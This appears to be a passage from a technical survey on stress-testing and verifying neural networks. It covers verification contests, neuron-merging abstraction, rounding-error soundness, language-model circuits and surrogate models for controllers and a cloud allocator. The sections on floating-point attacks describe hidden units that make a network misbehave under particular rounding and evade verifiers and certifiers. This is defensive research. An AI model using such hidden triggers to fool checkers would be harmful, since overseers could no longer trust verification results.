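A network may be in the contest even if no tool can answer every question about it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 2,575 questions in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The tool won again in 2026. It encloses each bend between straight lines, carries the resulting limits through the network on a graphics processor (GPU), and divides the problem when the limits are too loose. It doesn't rely mainly on a general-purpose solver.

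A test outside the contest's scoring gives a better idea of how often this fails. A contributor to the 2026 contest ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 questions for each of six image classifiers, all trained to be easier to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It left 6.6% of the questions unresolved on one seven-layer network and 14.3% on a wider version. The wider version was also harder on a second task (4.0% against 2.4%), but there was almost no difference on a third.

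Verifiers are still improving. Their speed depends heavily on which unit they divide the problem on, and Davis et al. (2026) made two verifiers consistently faster by having them look ahead at the effects of a division before making it. Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026, was built by two researchers in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so building a competitive verifier no longer takes years of programming. Better engineering can make many practical questions easier, but solving time still grows exponentially in the hardest cases.

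### Merging neurons into a smaller network

When a network is too large to solve, a tester can replace it with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's on the same input. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, do this by merging neurons (the network's units).

Merging arbitrary neurons could lower the output for some inputs. The method therefore first sorts the neurons in each hidden layer by whether their outgoing weights are positive or negative, and by whether increasing their values raises or lowers the final output. It splits a neuron that fits more than one of these groups into up to four copies, each with only some of the outgoing connections. The new network gives exactly the same outputs as the original but can have up to four times as many hidden neurons.

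The program can then merge any two neurons in the same layer and group. If higher values of these neurons raise the final output, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights for each input. If higher values lower the final output, it takes the smaller. In both cases, each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights. As long as the values entering the layer are never negative, each merge can only raise the final output or leave it unchanged, so the merged network is an over-approximation of the original. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

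In the two-input example, the first unit has incoming weights 1 and −1, and the second has −1 and 1. Both have an outgoing weight of 1, and both raise the output, so they belong to the same group. The larger weight for each input is 1, and the outgoing weights add up to 2. The merged network is

2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

| Input (x1, x2) | Merged network | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
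| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 |

The merged network reaches its maximum of 4 at (1, 1), where the original outputs 0, its lowest possible value. The merged network is therefore useless here for finding the worst input. But because it over-approximates the original, its maximum still proves that the original never exceeds 4. If the rule were that the output must stay at or below 5, the tester could stop.

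### The refinement loop

If the rule is stricter, the tester needs a more accurate proxy. The standard procedure is counterexample-guided refinement, which uses each spurious worst case to decide what to correct. For the rule that the output must not exceed c, Elboher and colleagues use this loop:

1. Merge neurons to produce a small network.
2. Ask a solver for an input that takes the small network's output above c.
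3. If there is none, stop, because the original network obeys the rule too.
4. If the solver finds one, run it on the original network. If the output exceeds c there as well, stop, because the counterexample is genuine.
5. Otherwise, split a merged neuron and return to step 2.

Suppose c is 3 in the two-input example. The solver might return (1, 1), where the merged network outputs 4. The original outputs 0, so the counterexample is spurious, and the program splits the merged neuron. Because the example is so small, this restores the original network. Its maximum is 1, which proves that the rule holds. If c were 0.5, the solver might instead return (1, 0), where the original outputs 1. That counterexample is genuine, and the program would have found it without solving the original network.

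In a larger network, the program has to choose which neuron to split off. For each original neuron, it multiplies the change that merging made to an incoming weight by the change it made to the neuron's value on the spurious input, and it splits off the neuron with the largest product. In an example from the paper, three neurons have values of 1, 4 and 2 on the input (1, 0), and their incoming weights from the first input are also 1, 4 and 2. The merged neuron that replaced them has a value of 4, and its weight from that input is also 4. The largest product is 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so the program splits off the first.

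The loop always ends if the solver does, because the program merges neurons only in the first step. At worst, it splits every merged neuron and has to solve the full network. ARIsTEO, which refits a fast model after each false alarm, uses a similar loop, but its model isn't guaranteed to overestimate stress. Synthify, which tests AI controllers, and Sanjesh also refine their proxies.

Elboher and colleagues tested an existing solver, Marabou, on the ACAS Xu networks with and without merging, with a limit of 20 hours per question. Ninety questions were about rules specific to collision avoidance, such as advising no turn when the other aircraft is far away. The other 900 were about whether a small change in the sensor readings could change the advice to a particular alternative.

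| | Collision-avoidance rules | Small changes in readings |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 90 | 900 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Solved without merging | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Median time without merging | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Average neurons in final merged network | 385 | 104 |

The times cover only questions that both versions solved. Merging made the typical question much faster to solve in both sets, but it left 88 more questions unsolved in the larger set. This is probably because a very small network is enough when a rule holds comfortably, while a close case can require many rounds of splitting and end with a network larger than the original. The original networks have 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs, and on average even the solved questions in the smaller set ended with networks larger than this. Since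 the two versions fail on different questions, a tester with enough computers could run both and take whichever answer comes first.

The researchers also tried a cautious version that stops merging when the small network begins to break the rule on sample inputs. They expected it to need fewer corrections and therefore less time. But merging as far as possible was almost always faster, because the solver handled the very small networks so quickly that extra rounds added little time.

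### The verified network and the deployed one

Even an exact solver usually works on a mathematical description of the network in which numbers have unlimited precision. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the network in use computes a slightly different function.

Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of additions. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction before adding 1, the answer is 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and some vary the order from one run to the next.

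Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested how badly this could mislead verification tools. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added hidden units that compute sums like the one above. When rounding changes the sum, these units make the network give wrong answers. Two of their five modified networks react to the precision of the numbers and three to the order of addition.

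One of the precision-sensitive networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers, and the other did the reverse. The researchers tested the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, two processor types (CPU and GPU) and two batch sizes (one and ten images). With one library on a GPU, one of these networks classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten, even though the weights, images and hardware were the same.

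They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on 100 images. A verifier passed if, for every image, it detected that the modified network could misbehave. All of them passed on the easiest order-sensitive network, and four passed on the next. None passed on the precision-sensitive network they received or on the hardest order-sensitive one. The failure on the hardest one is less serious in practice, because none of the eight environments triggered its faulty behaviour. That network adds 512 ones, then a very large number, then the negative of that number. The result is 512 in the usual order but can fall to 0 if the computer adds the large number first.

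These were deliberate attacks by people who controlled the weights, so they don't show how often ordinary networks have the problem. Milder versions occur without an attacker. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke a rule on one computer but not on another, so they scored the 2025 contest twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. With the looser scoring, the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, a tool that infers a network's limits from sampled outputs, and from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV.

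Under the looser standard, a correct proof may appear wrong, because an input that comes within the tolerance of breaking a rule can count as a counterexample even when the rule holds exactly. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every reported counterexample in a fixed software environment. Near misses of up to 0.0001 in the output still earned full points but no longer counted against a tool that had proved the rule.

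A tester who only wants a stressful input can handle rounding errors by testing the input on the deployed system. Rounding errors are a more serious problem for a proof that no worse input exists.

### Certifying a network with its rounding errors

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, offers a proof method that allows for rounding. It applies to classifiers and asks whether any small change to an input could change the chosen category. The method first calculates a limit L on how fast the lead of the chosen category over a rival can shrink as the input changes. If changes have a size of at most ε, the lead can shrink by at most L·ε. An ordinary certifier of this type approves an input if

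lead > L·ε.

Murray adds a limit E on the total effect of rounding, at the input itself and everywhere within distance ε:

lead > L·ε + E.

L is already a cautious estimate, so Murray tested whether the extra term is needed, using an earlier certifier whose own calculations are exact and formally proved correct. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false approvals only for changes of about two millionths or less in size. It found none for changes of the usual size, which is up to 0.3 for handwritten digits.

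An attacker could make the problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. The additions almost disappear in exact arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers greatly increased the rounding errors, and 24 of the 9,549 images that the earlier certifier approved had a nearby image that the network classified differently. In a similar attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 7.9% of the approvals were false.

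The new certifier rejected all the false approvals that Murray had found. Its extra caution barely reduced the share of approved images for handwritten digits, from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, but using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 33.0%. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only about one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the drop on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes that drop to the size of CIFAR-10's inputs relative to the changes under test. With 16-bit numbers, the certifier approved nothing.

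The check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. It is fast because it doesn't solve the network exactly, so it may reject a safe image, and it doesn't produce a worst-case input. It also assumes that the computer follows standard rounding rules.

### Circuits as proxies for language models

Merging neurons keeps a mathematical guarantee but does little to explain what the network is doing. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, simplify language models by looking for a circuit, a small subset of a model's components that appears to perform a particular task. A circuit might be a good proxy because a solver could perhaps handle a few dozen components when it can't handle the whole model. But the search is useful only if the circuit matches the model on unusual inputs as well as typical ones.

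In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit and its full model differ most. They tested three published circuits. Two came from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and the third from a model with only four layers:

- The names circuit completes sentences such as "Afterwards, Ana and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ring to", where the answer is "Ana".
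- The years circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", where the answer is any two-digit number above 41.
- The code circuit predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

To run a circuit alone, the researchers kept its components working normally and replaced the signals from all other components with those the model produces on a different, randomly chosen input for the same task. They tried each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacements, for a total of a million pairs per circuit.

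The model and the circuit each give a probability for every possible next word. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up P·log(P/Q) over all words, where P is the model's probability and Q is the circuit's. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model gives one word a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 1%, the divergence is about 4.6, using natural logarithms.

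| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Highest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Code | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The names circuit often did worst when the sentence involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit become active in those contexts. If so, a search over the circuit would miss any failure that depends on those components. In seven of the ten worst cases for the code circuit, the replacement signals came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file". In these cases, the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the actual input.

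The years circuit did better. Its most likely answer still matched the model's in its ten worst cases. The largest divergences came from pairing a late year such as 94, which leaves few possible answers, with signals from an early year such as 01, which leaves many.

The test was harsher than the ones the circuits were designed for. The original names test, for example, changed only the names in the replacement sentence, while this one could also change the place and object. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the replacement signals, and a different way of running the circuit on its own could give lower figures.

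Sampling also gives a weaker guarantee than solving. The researchers calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to set an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. No number of random samples can set such a limit on the maximum, because the worst input may be too rare to appear. The researchers did not search the circuits for inputs that would make the full models misbehave, so their results show how wrong these proxies can be, but not how many useful stress inputs the proxies would produce.

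### How far exact solving is from large language models

Exact solving is far from working on large language models. The vision transformers in the 2026 contest use the same basic design as language models, but have at most 76,000 parameters, while some openly available language models have about a trillion. Their designers also simplified them to make verification possible, giving them only two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions in the input). They classify about 60% of images correctly into ten categories. Solvers in the contest only have to determine whether changing each colour value by at most 1/255 can alter the model's answer, and they have 100 seconds per question.

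Besides size, attention is a problem because it multiplies varying quantities together and uses exponentials, which the ReLU constraints above cannot express exactly. Verifiers can bound these functions with simpler ones, but the bounds loosen as layers accumulate. Most contest questions also allow only a small range around a known input, whereas a red-teamer wants to consider every prompt a user could type. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 pieces. A chatbot writes its answer one piece at a time and feeds each piece back into the model, so the constraints would need another copy of the network for every piece of the answer.

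The tester would also need a formula for the stress measure. A rule such as "the output stays below 3" is easy to write as a constraint, but nobody has an exact formula for how harmful an answer is. A second AI model could score the answers, but the solver would then have to handle that model too, and the result would be the worst case according to the scoring model.

Approximate certificates can be computed for larger networks than exact solvers can handle. Murray cites recent work that applies certification based on L to models with billions of parameters. Such a certificate guarantees a limit on the effect of small numerical changes to an input, which is much narrower than a guarantee about all possible prompts.

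The part of the contest closest to chatbot safety is safeNLP, a set of 1,080 questions about classifiers that recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. A proof covers only the small classifier, with 128 hidden units, that reads those numbers. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning, drew the smallest box that contained all their numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. A proof covers every point in the box, including many that may not correspond to any sentence, but a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen messages before they reach a larger model.

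## Replacing an AI component with a simpler model of it

When an AI component is too large to write out as constraints, a tester can put a simpler model in its place. The replacement might be a short program that imitates the component, a statistical description of its errors, or a model fitted to recorded runs. Unlike a merged network, the replacement is usually not guaranteed to overestimate stress, so the tester also needs a way to find where it is wrong.

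### Linear equations in place of a neural controller

Shi and colleagues built Synthify to test neural networks that control machines. In one of their examples, a simulated car drives at constant speed along a road with a canal on each side. At every step, the network receives the car's angle to the road, η, and its distance from the centre line, d, and returns a steering signal. The angle must stay within 90 degrees and the distance within 2 metres for 200 steps. The input x is the car's starting state.

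The network has hidden layers of 300, 250 and 200 units, so each steering decision takes about 126,000 multiplications. When PSY-TaLiRo, a standard falsification tool, searched this system 50 times, running the network took up 79% of the time. Synthify replaces the network with a single equation:

steering = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272

When η = 1 and d = 1, for example, the signal is about −0.38. A system with several outputs needs one equation per output. The controller for a line of eight cars has 15 inputs and 8 outputs, so modeling it takes eight equations with 128 coefficients in total.

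Synthify starts with random coefficients for the equation and tries 50 small random changes to them. It runs the control system with each variant, measures how far the equation's outputs are from the network's, and shifts the coefficients towards the changes that brought the outputs closer together. It repeats these steps many times.

Synthify then follows the refinement loop used for merged networks, but with simulated annealing in place of a solver. It searches for a starting state from which the car breaks a rule when the equation is in control, and checks each state it finds with the network in control. After a spurious violation, it adjusts the coefficients only once to match the network better on that run, to avoid overfitting the equation to a single input.

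Most of the systems have several limits, and a search that combines them tends to keep breaking the one that is easiest to break. Synthify therefore tries to break one limit at a time. It picks the limit at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the one that earlier runs came closest to breaking, or broke by the most.

Shi and colleagues compared the tools on eight simulated systems, with 50 searches per system and ten repetitions. The success rate is the share of searches that found a violation by the real network. The output error is the average difference between the equations' outputs and the network's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

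| System | Success, PSY-TaLiRo | Success, Synthify | Output error | Spurious violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8% | 100% | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| Pendulum | 0% | 100% | 0.14 | 4.4 |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 100% | 0.10 | 6.3 |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 100% | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 100% | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Line of four cars | 42.0% | 100% | 0.11 | 0 |
| Line of eight cars | 0% | 100% | 0.18 | 0 |
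| Oscillator | 99.0% | 100% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average | 54.5% | 100% | 0.19 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the difference in success comes from four systems, because PSY-TaLiRo succeeded at least 96% of the time on the others. On the five systems where both tools found violations, Synthify took 2.6 seconds per violation on average, and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2. Most of that gap comes from the line of four cars, where Synthify took 1.0 second and PSY-TaLiRo took 129. Synthify was 2 to 5.5 times as fast on the other four.

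With the equations in place, running the network took only 5% of Synthify's time and simulating the machine took 66%, so simplifying the controller further would save little time.

### Why a rough imitation was good enough

The equations' outputs had an average error of 0.19, about a fifth of the output range. Yet the search produced only 2.1 spurious violations for every 50 genuine ones, so the confirmation rate, the share of failures found on the proxy that also occur on the real system, was about 96%.

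One likely reason is that the equations replace only the controller. The original simulation still determines how the car moves, so the proxy matches the original on whether a given sequence of steering signals puts the car in the canal. Feedback also limits the effect of errors. If the equation steers too weakly at one step, the car drifts further from the centre line, and the larger d produces a stronger correction at the next step. Two controllers can therefore give different signals and still send the car along a similar path.

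Lower output error also did not mean fewer false alarms across systems, although Shi and colleagues expect closer imitations to produce fewer. In their results, the equations for the self-driving car and the quadcopter were the most accurate but had 3.5 and 6.3 false alarms, while those for the oscillator were the least accurate and had none. For this search, the equations have to fail from the same starting states as the network, and output error does not measure that directly.

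A bad proxy wastes time or misses failures, but the check on the real network keeps it from adding false violations to the report. When the researchers turned off the refitting, the success rate fell from 100% to 87.5%, and the share of limits that Synthify broke fell from 83.9% to 71.4%. Both rates fell by 12.5 percentage points, or one eighth, which would fit a complete failure on one of the eight systems and no change on the rest, although the paper gives only averages for this test.

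Removing the equations cut the success rate to 51.7% and made the searches take eight times as long, so even an uncorrected imitation was much better than none. Speed can't explain the higher success rate with the equations, because both versions had 50 searches. The equations respond smoothly to changes in the state, which may give simulated annealing a clearer direction, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

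The choice of systems also helped. Shi and colleagues started with a set of 15 and left out seven that had never broken a rule in earlier experiments. In ten minutes, Synthify found between 24 and 627 violations per system. When failures are that common, the search can succeed even if the proxy misses many of them. A tester who wants the worst failure, or the only one, needs a better proxy. The linear equations are especially unlikely to reveal a failure caused by a quirk of the network, such as a sudden wrong turn in a narrow range of states, because they can't reproduce the quirk.

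Synthify also succeeded in every search on three systems with larger controllers of 2,900 units each. The number of inputs probably limits the method more than the size of the network does. None of the eight controllers has more than 18 inputs, whereas a small colour image has 3,072, so the proxy would need 3,073 coefficients for each output. Shi and colleagues suggest compressing such inputs first or using a small neural network as the proxy.

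### Error rates in place of a cloud provider's predictors

Some AI components make predictions that an ordinary algorithm then acts on. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar et al., 2025) studies a large cloud provider's system for placing virtual machines (VMs) on physical servers. A VM is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Users often request more capacity than they need, so one model predicts whether a VM will use at least 65% of its processor capacity. Another predicts whether it will run for more than two hours. A packing rule then chooses a server where the VM fits tightly.

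If the processor model underestimates how much processor capacity several VMs on the same server will use, the VMs can overload the server, and the provider has to move some of them while they are running. The stress measure is the number of overloaded servers, compared with the number the same packing rule would produce if every prediction were correct.

Each model consists of many decision trees, which Sanjesh, a tool that builds on MetaOpt, leaves out of its main search. Instead, for each VM in a sequence of requests, a solver chooses both the models' predictions and the VM's actual behavior. Without further limits, the solver could make every prediction wrong. Sanjesh therefore uses production records to measure how often each model is right, how often both are wrong about the same VM, and how common each type of VM is, and adds these rates as constraints.

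A model that is right 70% of the time will not be right exactly 7 times in every 10. The paper's example allows between 6 and 8 correct predictions. If xᵢ is 1 when prediction i is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the constraint is

6 ≤ x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ ≤ 8.

Bostandoost and colleagues describe this range as covering 99.99% of plausible outcomes, but it covers only about 70% if the predictions are independent. The chances of 6, 7 and 8 correct predictions are about 20%, 27% and 23%. The rule in the paper's appendix gives a much wider range. It takes the expected number, N·p, and allows 3.89 standard deviations on either side, where one standard deviation is √(N·p·(1 − p)):

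- For 10 predictions, this gives 7 ± 5.6, or 2 to 10 correct.
- For 200 predictions, it gives 140 ± 25.2, or 115 to 165 correct.

The range for 10 predictions allows almost any accuracy, so Sanjesh needs long sequences. The researchers mostly used 200 VMs. Even with that many, a model with 70% accuracy could be right only 57.5% of the time.

These constraints limit the number of errors but mostly don't restrict which predictions are wrong. If 3 predictions out of 10 are wrong, there are 120 ways to choose which 3, and the solver searches for the most harmful. A scenario can therefore satisfy every constraint and still be very unlikely as a whole.

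One advantage of describing a model only by its error rates is that the model doesn't have to exist. The researchers asked what would happen if the processor model's accuracy rose by 10% while 90% of its predictions stayed the same, and the worst risk that Sanjesh could find fell by half. The numbers in such a question must be consistent, which Sanjesh checks before it starts the search. For example, if the current model is right about 70% of VMs and the new one about 80%, there must be at least 50% that both get right.

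The solver could handle only 10 to 20 VMs within a few hours, and with 200 it found nothing in 24 hours. Sanjesh therefore divides the sequence into groups of five, allows up to 30 minutes for each, and carries the state of the servers from one group to the next. The result is only a lower bound on the worst case under the constraints.

### Turning predictions back into requests

The solver may choose a combination of predictions that the models never make together, because both models use some of the same information, such as the VM's size and arrival time. For example, there may be no request that one model would label "low processor use" and the other "short-lived". In a second phase, Sanjesh therefore searches for request features that make the actual decision trees produce the chosen predictions. Solving with the full trees is too slow, so Sanjesh shortens them and restores branches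 where necessary, using another version of the refinement loop.

A small model from the paper shows how this works. The model has one tree for each of two categories, A and B, and chooses the category with the higher score:

- A scores 0.3 if the first feature is at most 4. Otherwise, it scores 0.8 if the second feature is at most 2, and 0.1 if it is higher.
- B scores 0.2 if the second feature is at most 5, and 0.9 if it is higher.

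Suppose Sanjesh is searching for a request that the model puts in B. It cuts A's tree after the first test and gives the missing part its lowest score, 0.1, which makes B as easy to reach as possible. The solver might return the features (6, 1), where the shortened trees give A 0.1 and B 0.2. But A's full tree scores 0.8 there, so the real model would put the request in A. Sanjesh restores the missing branch and searches again. The solver might now return (6, 6), where A's full tree scores 0.1 and B scores 0.9.

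If no request leads to B with the shortened trees, none can with the full ones, so Sanjesh rules out that combination of predictions and repeats the first phase. In the researchers' test, this method found every possible combination within an hour, and all but one within five minutes. With the full trees, the solver found only 57% of the combinations in five minutes.

An invented VM's real behaviour is harder to work out because no formula exists for it. The researchers train additional models that memorise the recorded VMs, but acknowledge that such models generalise poorly. For a request unlike any in the records, Sanjesh can determine what the deployed models would predict but cannot reliably estimate whether they would be right.

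### Comparison with replayed requests

Cloud operators usually estimate the risk of overload by replaying recorded requests in a simulation. Bostandoost and colleagues compared Sanjesh with this method using records from three weekdays in July 2024, each with millions of requests.

| Requests | Overload risk relative to replay |
|---|---|
| Recorded requests, replayed | 1 |
| Sequence found by Sanjesh | up to 4 |
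| The same requests in random order | about 3.5 |
| Only those requests that occur in the records, with the rest drawn at random from the records | about 2 |

Shuffling the requests reduced the risk only slightly, so the danger comes mainly from which VMs arrive together rather than their exact order. The last row is the best evidence that the problem is realistic, because every request in it really occurred. It also suggests that about half of the highest figure depends on requests that weren't in the records.

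The researchers also report that 46% of what Sanjesh found has a close match in the records. In one place they apply this figure to whole sequences of arrivals that differ from recorded ones only by shifts of less than 20 minutes, and in another to combinations of request features. Matches for whole sequences would be much stronger evidence, because they would mean that the harmful mixtures had nearly occurred already, while matches for feature combinations would show only that requests with those features exist.

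Replay is also a weak baseline because it doesn't search. The median risk Sanjesh found was only 1.6 times what a genetic algorithm found in the same running time. Although the paper presents interactions between models as the main danger, most of the risk in this system came from the processor model. In a version with a third model that predicts memory use, errors by all three models produced only 6% more risk than errors by the processor model alone.

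All of these figures come from simulations of the allocator. They show that requests like those in the records can combine in harmful ways that replaying the records misses. A live test on real servers would be needed to show whether the servers become overloaded as predicted, how many VMs the provider then has to move, and whether customers' programs slow down. Measuring how often such mixtures arrive on their own would take months of monitoring in addition to a live test, because three weekdays of records include no weekends or seasonal peaks.

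### Models fitted to recorded runs

A tester who can't separate the AI component from the rest of the system can fit a model to the behaviour of the whole. ARIsTEO, the tool by Menghi and colleagues that found violations in a satellite model, starts with a single recorded run. For the satellite, one simulated day provides about 2.8 million readings. An engineer first chooses the form of the equation. A simple choice is

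y(t) = a·y(t − 1) + b·u(t − 1),

where u is the input, y is the output, and the software finds the a and b that fit the recorded run best. Refitting adds the run from a spurious violation to the data and recalculates a and b, but never changes the form of the equation.

This can leave errors that refitting can't repair. Suppose the fitted values are a = 0.5 and b = 1, and the input stays at its maximum of 1. The predicted output then rises from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. If a mechanical stop keeps the real output from rising above 1.5, the real system can never break a rule that the output must stay below 1.8, but the equation predicts a violation at the fourth step. No values of a and b reproduce the stop, so refitting can only redistribute the error.

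Menghi and colleagues tried 35 versions of the equations and chose one by how often and how quickly it led to real violations. They did not select it for the accuracy of its predictions. They then used it on the same five public models for their comparison with the standard tool, which probably favoured ARIsTEO somewhat. The 24% advantage that they report is in percentage points. Averaged over the five models, ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48% of runs and the standard tool in 24%, so it was twice as successful. The gain was very uneven:

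| Model | Standard tool | ARIsTEO |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 8% | 95% |
| Car model from Toyota | 85% | 100% |
| Health-care model | 12% | 31% |
| Two smart-home models | 7% | 6% |

The smart-home models have more outputs and shorter runs, which makes it harder to fit an accurate equation. On the satellite, ARIsTEO found every violation in its first round, so a model based on one day was good enough and was never refitted. Synthify's results without refitting are clearer evidence that refitting helps.

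Researchers can also use a fitted model to choose which tests to run. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) wanted large sets of passing and failing inputs to learn rules for when a system fails. Their program uses the fitted model to predict a score for each new input, where a negative score means failure, and tracks the model's average error. If the error is 2 and the prediction is 8, the true score probably lies between 6 and 10, so the program records a pass without running the system. If the prediction is −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both passing and failing scores, so the program runs the test and refits the model with the result.

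A single prediction can be off by more than the average error, so some of the skipped tests would have had the opposite result to the one predicted. The program fits seven types of model and always uses the one with the lowest error. With this method, about 1.4% of its pass and fail labels were wrong on average. The rules learned from these labels predicted the outcome of new tests with 83% accuracy, but 28% of the failures they predicted did not happen.

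Some of the rules were more useful than a list of failures. One predicted that an aircraft autopilot would fail to reach a set altitude if the pilot kept the nose pointing down and the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds, conditions in which no autopilot could be expected to climb. The researchers call such failures "spurious" because the input is unreasonable, even though the real system does fail on it. According to the aircraft's handbook, 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described unreasonable inputs. A network engineer confirmed all seven rules for a system that manages internet traffic, including one about combined traffic that he could not have worked out from experience.

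Jodat and colleagues also warn against judging a testing method by the number of failures it finds, because small changes to one failing input can produce many more failures with the same cause. The hundreds of violations Synthify found in ten minutes probably include many near-duplicates.

Surrogates for AI agents often learn from existing records. INDAGO, a tool described in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), uses an agent's logs to predict the probability that it will fail in a given environment, then searches for environments where that probability is high. *DreamTest* (2026) introduces a more detailed proxy, a neural network that learns from the agent's training log how a situation changes from one step to the next. The method runs the slow simulator only to check the most promising tests. Training logs take little extra work to collect, but they may include many mistakes that the finished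 agent no longer makes.

A surrogate can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a neural network trained on tests of a drone flying one mission. To reuse it on other missions, the researchers convert obstacle positions to a common frame of reference based on the flight path. The share of critical tests rose from about 10% with random generation to 42%, but the network's predictions were less reliable for missions with differently shaped paths.

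### What each method needs and what it misses

The methods differ in how much a tester has to know about the system.

| | Linear equations (Synthify) | Error rates (Sanjesh) | Fitted model (ARIsTEO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | A controller that can be run separately and a simulation of the machine | Production records, the prediction models, and the allocation algorithm written as constraints | At least one recorded run and the ability to run more |
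| What is guaranteed | Each reported violation occurs with the real controller in the simulation | Each scenario stays within the chosen error ranges, and the real models make the stated predictions | Each reported violation occurs on the original model |
| What is lost | Sharp or irregular behaviour of the network | Most of the link between particular requests and errors | Behaviour that is missing from the data or doesn't fit the equation |

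Refitting is more likely to correct a proxy's overestimates of failure than its underestimates, because the search favors inputs with a high predicted probability of failure. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) defines the gap between a proxy and the real agent as the agent's true probability of failure minus the predicted one. If the proxy predicts 40% and the true probability is 10%, the gap is −0.3, and the search will probably test that input and correct the proxy. If the proxy predicts 10% and the true probability is 40%, the gap is 0.3, and the search may never test the input.

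Synthify and ARIsTEO can both miss failures that the proxy doesn't predict, because they run the real component or system only after the proxy has predicted a violation. Jodat and colleagues' method also runs tests when the prediction is uncertain, so it can find failures that the proxy narrowly missed, but it still skips inputs that the proxy wrongly predicts are safe by a wide margin. A tester can reduce the problem by using some of the available test runs on random inputs.

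Error rates could avoid this problem in principle, because the constraints allow every pattern of predictions within the chosen ranges, including ones the real models would never produce. If the constraints described the packing rule correctly and the solver found the true maximum, that maximum would be an upper bound on the overload that any sequence within those ranges could cause. With 200 VMs, Sanjesh has to split the problem into groups and loses this bound.

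## Conditions under which a proxy's worst case is the real worst case

A tester who treats the proxy's worst case as the real one relies on three premises:

- The real worst case is among the inputs that the tester allows.
- The search has found the proxy's maximum.
- The proxy doesn't score any input much too high or much too low.

The first condition depends on how the tester defines X. A solver can sometimes prove the second. The third is the hardest to establish because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried on the real system.

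### A guarantee from the largest error

Suppose the proxy's score g(x) and the real stress f(x) differ by at most e on every allowed input. Let p be the proxy's worst case and w the real one. Then:

- f(p) ≥ g(p) − e, because the proxy overestimates p by at most e.
- g(p) ≥ g(w), because p has the highest score on the proxy.
- g(w) ≥ f(w) − e, because the proxy underestimates w by at most e.

If a proxy's score is never more than e away from the real score f, then the input p that maximises the proxy has a real score within 2e of the real maximum. That is, f(p) ≥ f(w) − 2e, where w is the input that maximises f. *Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the same bound for a minimisation problem and notes that it holds for any proxy whose error is bounded in this way.

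A loss of 2e can occur. Suppose e is 1, the real worst case has a stress of 8 and a proxy score of 7, and another input has a stress of 6 and a proxy score of 7. The two tie on the proxy, so the search may return the second, whose stress is 2 below the maximum. If the solver stops early with a best score up to d below the proxy's maximum, the bound on the loss becomes 2e + d.

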